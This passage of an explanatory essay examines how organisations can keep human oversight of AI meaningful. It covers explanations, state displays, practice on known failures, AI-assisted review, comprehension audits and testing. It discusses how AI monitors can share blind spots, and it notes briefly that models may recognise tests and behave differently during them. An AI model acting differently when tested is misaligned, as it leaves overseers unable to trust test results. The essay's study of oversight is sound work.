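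He has a stronger case when he asks for evidence before an agency relies on its overseers. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively" and that the overseers are competent. Although it does not expressly require a deployer to show that its overseers catch errors, an authority could interpret both requirements strictly. It might ask the benefits office to slip 50 drafts with known errors into the caseworkers' queues and report how many they caught. If they caught only ten, the office would struggle to argue that its training records proved their competence.

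## How understanding can be kept, and when oversight can do without it

If the benefits office's caseworkers catch only ten of the fifty planted errors, what the office should do next depends on why they missed the other forty.

| Why caseworkers miss errors | Remedies that address this |
|---|---|
| Nobody can read the model's reasons from its weights | Explanations of outputs, or a simpler model |
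| The system has too many functions, settings and modes | Displays of its current state, fewer settings, a narrower task |
| Staff rarely see the cases on which it fails | Practice on known failures |
| Staff have stopped working through claims themselves | Unaided practice, or audits of what they understand |
| The supplier, the contractor and the caseworkers each know only part of the story | A shared list of failures, and displays that show what each part did |

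### Explanations of outputs

If a draft says only "refuse", the agent can be made to give its reasons, but in studies, adding explanations to AI advice has improved people's decisions only slightly. Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation, including lists of the most important inputs, similar past cases and written arguments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose among fixed options. People who had AI advice with explanations did about half a standard deviation better than people with no help, enough to move an average person to the 70th percentile. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, this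 second gain was 0.05 standard deviations and could easily be chance. No type of explanation was significantly better than the others.

A small average can hide large effects in opposite directions. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students 15 cases each, with five possible drugs to choose from. The students first estimated how likely each drug was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and revised their estimates. About half the students, chosen at random, also saw the AI's reasoning, which changed their accuracy as follows:

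| Students | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Skilled students who were suitably unsure of themselves | +3.6 points | −12.4 points |

Because the AI was usually right, explanations helped overall, by 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points. The same calculation for the skilled, unsure students gives a loss of about 0.7 points. A hospital that only wants more correct prescriptions might still choose to show explanations, but an overseer must catch the AI's errors, and explanations made the students worse at that.

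Khanna and colleagues think this happened because the AI's reasoning sounded equally good whether its answer was right or wrong, and the students took good-sounding reasoning as a sign that the answer was right. They suggest showing explanations only when the AI is very confident. That would be awkward in the benefits office, which must give claimants reasons for every refusal, and it would work only if the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

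Other experiments found that explanations do more to make people agree with an AI than to help them judge whether it is right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 innovations. AI advice improved their decisions. Adding written reasons made them follow the advice more often but didn't improve their decisions further. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37% of questions correctly alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance but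 didn't make decisions more accurate on average.

Showing more of a system's inner workings can have the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people also saw the AI's separate assessments from each source. When the two assessments agreed, these people followed the AI more often, whether or not it was right. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so people were wrong to treat agreement as proof but lost nothing by ignoring disagreement. In a real system, disagreement might be a useful warning, and people might learn to use it with practice.

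Expertise gives some protection against being swayed by AI. DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes a study of skin diagnosis in which trained clinicians were much better than lay people at resisting AI explanations that contradicted their own judgement. The skilled students in Khanna's experiment were unsure of their answers, which may be why the AI's responses could lead them to abandon correct ones.

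Explanations are probably most useful when the reader can check them. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts how they rely on AI better than whether they are given an explanation. For example, a caseworker who reads "I searched 20 of 26 files and found no lease" knows where to look, but a fluent paragraph arguing that the claimant has not proved her tenancy gives the caseworker no reason to check.

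### Displays of the system's state

Displays mainly help with lost awareness. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* recommends that AI systems in safety-critical work show their current mode, their assessment of the situation, the reliability of their data and their confidence in each recommendation. It also recommends that they alert the operator when she needs to intervene.

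Evidence that such displays improve performance is mixed. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. HFES cites other studies in which transparency significantly reduced poor outcomes. An average may not be very informative because the displays differ so much. A large red "AUTOMATIC" on the caseworker's screen and a graph of the model's confidence both count as transparency, but they solve different problems.

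An office that adds confidence scores to its drafts should test them on drafts with known errors before assuming that they help. In Khanna's experiment, some students saw a single recommendation from the AI, and others saw its top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who didn't.

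### Practice on known failures

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for over-reliance into two groups. The first makes people weigh the evidence themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. This can reduce over-reliance, but it takes more effort, and a caseworker with forty drafts a day may not have time. The second teaches people when the AI is reliable.

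Practice can teach this far faster than ordinary work. If the agent fails on one claim in 500 and a caseworker reads forty drafts a day, she will take 625 working days, or nearly three years, to see fifty failures. A trainer who has collected fifty failures can show them to her in a day or two. According to MIT News, MIT researchers have developed a similar training phase, in which people discover an AI's strengths and weaknesses for themselves before they work with it. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that telling people about an AI's weaknesses also helped.

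People also need to find out whether their answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review. For each study, they compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they got both explanations and correct answers, it did 0.30 standard deviations better.

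This result is encouraging but tentative. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers, and none assigned this feedback at random, so those ten may have differed from the others in other ways. The estimate of 0.30 is also uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Still, the result may explain why so many experiments on explanations are disappointing. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session with no feedback, which is a poor way to learn when to trust an explanation.

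Caseworkers at the benefits office also get little feedback, because some claimants who are wrongly refused never appeal. The office could have a senior colleague reassess a random sample of claims using the documents and send the caseworkers the results within the week. It would have to repeat the training after updates, as HFES recommends.

Overseers seem to want to know where an AI is weak. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as looking for undeserved marks where they knew the AI was weak. These were design workshops rather than a trial, so they show what participants found useful, but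 not whether participants caught more errors that way.

### Simpler models and narrower tasks

The office could use a model that people can read instead of explaining an opaque one. If a score adds points for five listed facts, people can see exactly why a claim scored 75. Haag's review provides little evidence about this option, because most of its studies added explanations to an opaque model afterwards.

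A simpler model may make more errors, but the office should compare models by the errors that remain after review. Suppose that a complex model gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and caseworkers catch 10% of those errors, leaving 45. A simple model gets 70 wrong, but caseworkers catch 40% because they can see how it works, leaving 42, slightly fewer than the complex model. If the simple model got 90 wrong, 54 would remain, and the office should choose the complex one. These catch rates are invented, and the office would have to measure its own. For some tasks, such as reading claimants' letters, there may be no simple model that is good enough.

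Narrowing the task is often easier than replacing the model. The office could let its agent handle only claims with 20 files or fewer, in English, from people who haven't moved in the past year. Caseworkers would then need to know much less about how the agent fails. Tsamados and colleagues point out that unforeseen situations become less likely if an organisation simplifies either the system or the setting where it works. They also discuss a proposal to specify in advance the conditions in which a system may operate, and to call in a human when those conditions aren't met. But in a complex setting nobody can list all the conditions that matter, and the office might never think, for example, of excluding claims that involve renumbered streets.

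The support for narrowing comes mostly from accident reports and engineering logic, since few researchers have run trials of it. Narrowing also creates extra work, because caseworkers must process the excluded claims by hand. That work would keep them in practice, but on different claims from the ones they oversee.

### Using a second AI to explain the first

When an agent produces more than people can read, they can have another AI read it. The OpenAI researcher roon wrote that there was "no choice but to ask another astra" to read the output of Astra, one of the company's models. In the benefits office, a second AI could read all forty of the agent's logs and flag the drafts the caseworker should doubt.

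How much this helps depends on whether the two AIs fail on the same drafts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. If the second AI misses 20% of errors at random, ten remain. But if 30 of the errors come from the search tool's 20-file limit, and the second AI uses the same tool, it misses all 30 plus 20% of the other 20, so 34 remain. A caseworker who has seen two AIs agree may also be less likely to look for the remaining errors, just as the car buyers trusted assessments that agreed.

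Someone then has to know when to trust the second AI. Adding a third AI to check it would leave the same problem, so the office eventually has to rely on a person's understanding or on a test. A test is feasible if the second AI has a narrow job. The office can give it 200 drafts with known errors and count how many of the errors it finds, without knowing how it finds them. The office can also require the second AI to cite evidence, such as "the lease is file 23", which a caseworker can check in a minute without understanding either system. Interpretability research might one day allow a more direct check of the models, but so far it gives only partial explanations.

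Letting AI decide whether an explanation makes sense to people is less safe. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested AI models as stand-ins for human participants in experiments on explanations. In one of two tasks, the models, unlike the people in the original study, were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. An AI may therefore find an explanation clear because it could do the task without one.

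Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an extra safeguard, but not as a substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is an adequate one. They cite research in which AI critiques helped human reviewers. But they know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using "scalable oversight" methods in production. These methods stretch limited human attention to supervise very capable AI.

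### Comprehension audits

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed that independent auditors question the staff of AI laboratories about their own work. These comprehension audits address the loss of understanding that comes from delegating work to AI. They build on Lin and colleagues' idea of a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, by specifying who tests it and what happens when people fall short. An audit would go like this:

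1. **Selecting the work.** Auditors with expert knowledge spend time inside the laboratory and follow its projects. They choose one "contribution", such as a new dataset or a change to how the laboratory trains its models, even if it consists of hundreds of separate AI runs. They pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of little human review.
2. **Preparing.** The auditors study the code, experiments and records without telling the team. If they decide not to hold an audit, they write a report explaining why. They can't skip contributions that were part of the random sample.
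3. **Questioning the team.** The people responsible get short notice, so that they can't cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
4. **Grading.** The team passes, passes on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fails. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important part. One critical gap is enough to fail.
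5. **Halting.** After a failure, the laboratory pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has shown that it has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory withdraws the affected releases.
6. **Appealing.** The team can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that nobody gains extra time to study. The halt stays in force in the meantime.

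The auditors expect different depths of understanding for different subjects:

| Depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | The design, what the code does, and how the team worked and made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| No more than the field as a whole understands | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

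Comprehension audits exempt model internals because nobody can fully explain them. If auditors demanded a full explanation, every team would fail, and the grades wouldn't distinguish careful teams from careless ones. The exemption is reasonable, but a team could pass without knowing when its model will behave badly, so the audits can't replace tests of the model.

A laboratory wouldn't have to audit every contribution. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 25%, 17 audits find at least one 99% of the time. With *f* = 5%, they do so only 58% of the time, so auditors looking for rarer problems need warning signs to guide them. These figures hold only if an audit always exposes a gap in understanding. If audits expose only half of the gaps, the 99% falls to about 90%.

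No laboratory has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading criteria immature. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, without binding halts. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' onboarding. That is little time for a leading laboratory, but the audits would be hard to extend to every software company.

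The pilot would measure cost and whether auditors agree on grades. If it found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. The pilot also wouldn't show that audited teams build safer AI. An earlier experiment suggests a side benefit, since Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

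Outside pressure could weaken the audits. Auditors might depend on the laboratory for income or access, and a laboratory racing its competitors has reason to avoid a halt. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour mandatory audits by accredited outsiders in the longer term. They also say failures should not affect anyone's performance review.

The benefits office could apply the central idea by having a senior colleague interview each of its 30 caseworkers once a quarter. Each caseworker would explain, without the agent's help, two decisions she recently signed. At 20 minutes each, the interviews would take only ten hours a quarter.

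### The case for tests and track records

People constantly rely on things they don't understand, which casts doubt on the assumption behind all these remedies that people need to understand what they oversee. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and few people with a bank account could explain how the bank manages its risks. People can reasonably trust the medicine because there is evidence that it works, and the bank because rules limit the damage if it fails. Perhaps overseers of AI should ask for the same kinds of evidence and rules.

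Some medical researchers make this argument about AI. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* quotes a proposal to validate AI models rigorously, as a more direct way to achieve what explanations are meant to achieve. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI finds tumours can compare its answers with biopsy results. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can be persuasive and still give little evidence that a prediction is dependable. For AI that works with no human operator, HFES would require certification based on tests showing that the AI is at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people, including in hazardous conditions.

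Testing can also put a numerical limit on a system's error rate, which understanding rarely does. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the office checks 3,000 randomly chosen claims and finds no wrongful refusals, it can be fairly sure that the rate is below about 0.1%. For an office that decides 50,000 claims a year, that still allows up to about 50 wrongful refusals annually.

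The comparison with medicines and banks is weaker than it looks. Unlike aspirin, an AI system can change with an update, and it can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Customers can ignore a bank's risk models partly because specialists review them, so somebody still has to understand the models. But the argument shows that the person who uses a system, or even signs its decisions, need not be the one who understands it.

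### Teaming instead of supervision

Because AI is difficult to supervise, Tsamados and colleagues propose that people and AI work as a team instead, passing tasks back and forth and correcting each other throughout. They argue that supervision suits machines with fixed tasks and predictable faults. Modern AI models work too fast for a supervisor to follow, don't reliably detect their own limits, and vary so much that the supervisor may not know what an abnormal output looks like. A supervisor also steps in only when something goes wrong.

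They set four requirements for such a team:

- a shared picture of the task, of each member's role and of what each can and can't do;
- communication in both directions, including warnings of faults and doubts;
- commitment to agreed actions, so that departures from them are noticeable;
- conventions that develop as the team works together.

In the benefits office, the agent might sort the documents, ask the caseworker whether a letter counts as proof of tenancy, and draft the decision after she answers. She would stay in practice and see more of how the agent works than if she only approved finished drafts. Teaming is therefore a promising way to keep skills from fading through disuse.

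But it still depends on understanding, because the first requirement is largely a mental model of the AI. Tsamados and colleagues call that requirement arguably the hardest to meet. An update could also disrupt the team's conventions, and the caseworker has to keep track of flexible roles as well.

The evidence for teaming is thin as well. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies, most of which used laboratory simulations and games over short periods, and they admit real-world tests are badly needed. A related approach, adaptive automation, shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined studies of this approach and found that it reliably reduced operators' workload and moderately improved their performance. This supports flexible roles, but it doesn't show that teams notice an AI's errors better than supervisors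 do.

### When a human in the loop makes results worse

A more radical objection is that some systems work better without a human involved in each decision. The review that Berger and colleagues re-analysed found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when they were less accurate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists examples from radiology, baggage screening and matching faces to photographs. A person reviewing a very accurate AI does more harm than good unless they are far more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one.

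Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, applies this to weapons. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, gives three arguments:

1. Whether a human improves safety is a question of fact. A ship's defences against fast missiles may work better without one, and then safety is no reason to keep her in the loop.
2. Human control can be an illusion even when there is plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators wrongly distrust it whenever something like a school bus is near the target, the developers may change the display until they agree with it. The operators still approve each target, but the developers have designed the display to win their approval.
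3. There is no moral difference between choosing one target and defining a type of target within an area, provided that the information is equally good.

The second argument is the most relevant to understanding. Changing a display to correct a real mistake isn't wrong in itself, and the benefits office would do the same if caseworkers kept misreading a score. But the change could also remove a cue that would matter in a case nobody tested. For example, if a real school bus appears, an operator whose display no longer shows it can't object.

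The third argument depends heavily on the condition about information. An operator who picks one target knows the situation at that moment, while one who defines a type of target has to predict what will be in the area later, when civilians may have arrived.

The statistical evidence also has limits. "The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better. Most of the experiments gave people no feedback, so they may underestimate what trained reviewers can do. They also measured accuracy on individual cases, which is only one part of oversight. The office could remove the caseworker from routine approvals and still keep people to watch for patterns, investigate complaints and stop the system.

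Davidovic wants the same things as supporters of human control, including fewer civilian deaths. She worries that pretend control distracts people from better safeguards, or from deciding not to use AI at all.

### When testing can replace understanding

Whether an organisation can rely on testing instead of understanding depends on three conditions:

- **The system is stable.** Test results describe the version that the office tested, in the conditions of the test. If the supplier replaces the model or rent law changes, the office needs new results before it can rely on the system again.
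- **The tests are representative.** The best test cases are a random sample of real claims whose correct outcomes the office has established independently. Such a sample includes large files in the right proportion, even if nobody has realised that they cause errors. But it can't include events that haven't happened yet, such as the first renumbering of an estate. The system must also behave the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.
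- **Errors are reversible.** Somebody has to notice an error in time and be able to undo it. It also has to affect few enough people that the office can put things right.

These conditions depend on the use as well as on the technology:

| Use | Stable? | Representative tests? | Reversible errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the benefits office's post | Yes, if the version is fixed | Yes, thousands of old letters | Yes, staff can forward a misdirected letter |
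| Refusing benefits | Only between updates and changes in the law | For common claims | Partly, since the office can repay money but not undo an eviction |
| Patriot missiles in 2003 | The setting had changed | No, there were far more friendly aircraft than missiles | No |
| AI agents that help train the next AI model | No, models and methods change often | Doubtful, because the work is new | Sometimes, but retraining is expensive |

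For sorting the post, the office needs only good test results and an occasional check. For refusals, it can take steps that each reduce what the caseworker has to know about the agent. It could fix the model version for a year, send unusual claims to a caseworker, and keep paying rent money until an appeal is over.

Someone still has to understand enough to notice when a condition no longer holds. When the council renumbers the estate, last year's test results become unreliable, but nothing in them shows it. An analyst who knows that changes of address affect the scores can stop the suspensions and order a new test.

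An AI laboratory has fewer ways to meet the conditions, because the purpose of its work is to change the system and a hidden flaw can carry over into the next model. If it replaces each version every few months, it also can't wait for a long track record with any of them. The argument for requiring human understanding is therefore stronger there than in the benefits office, even though the laboratory's staff have more to understand and less time in which to do so.
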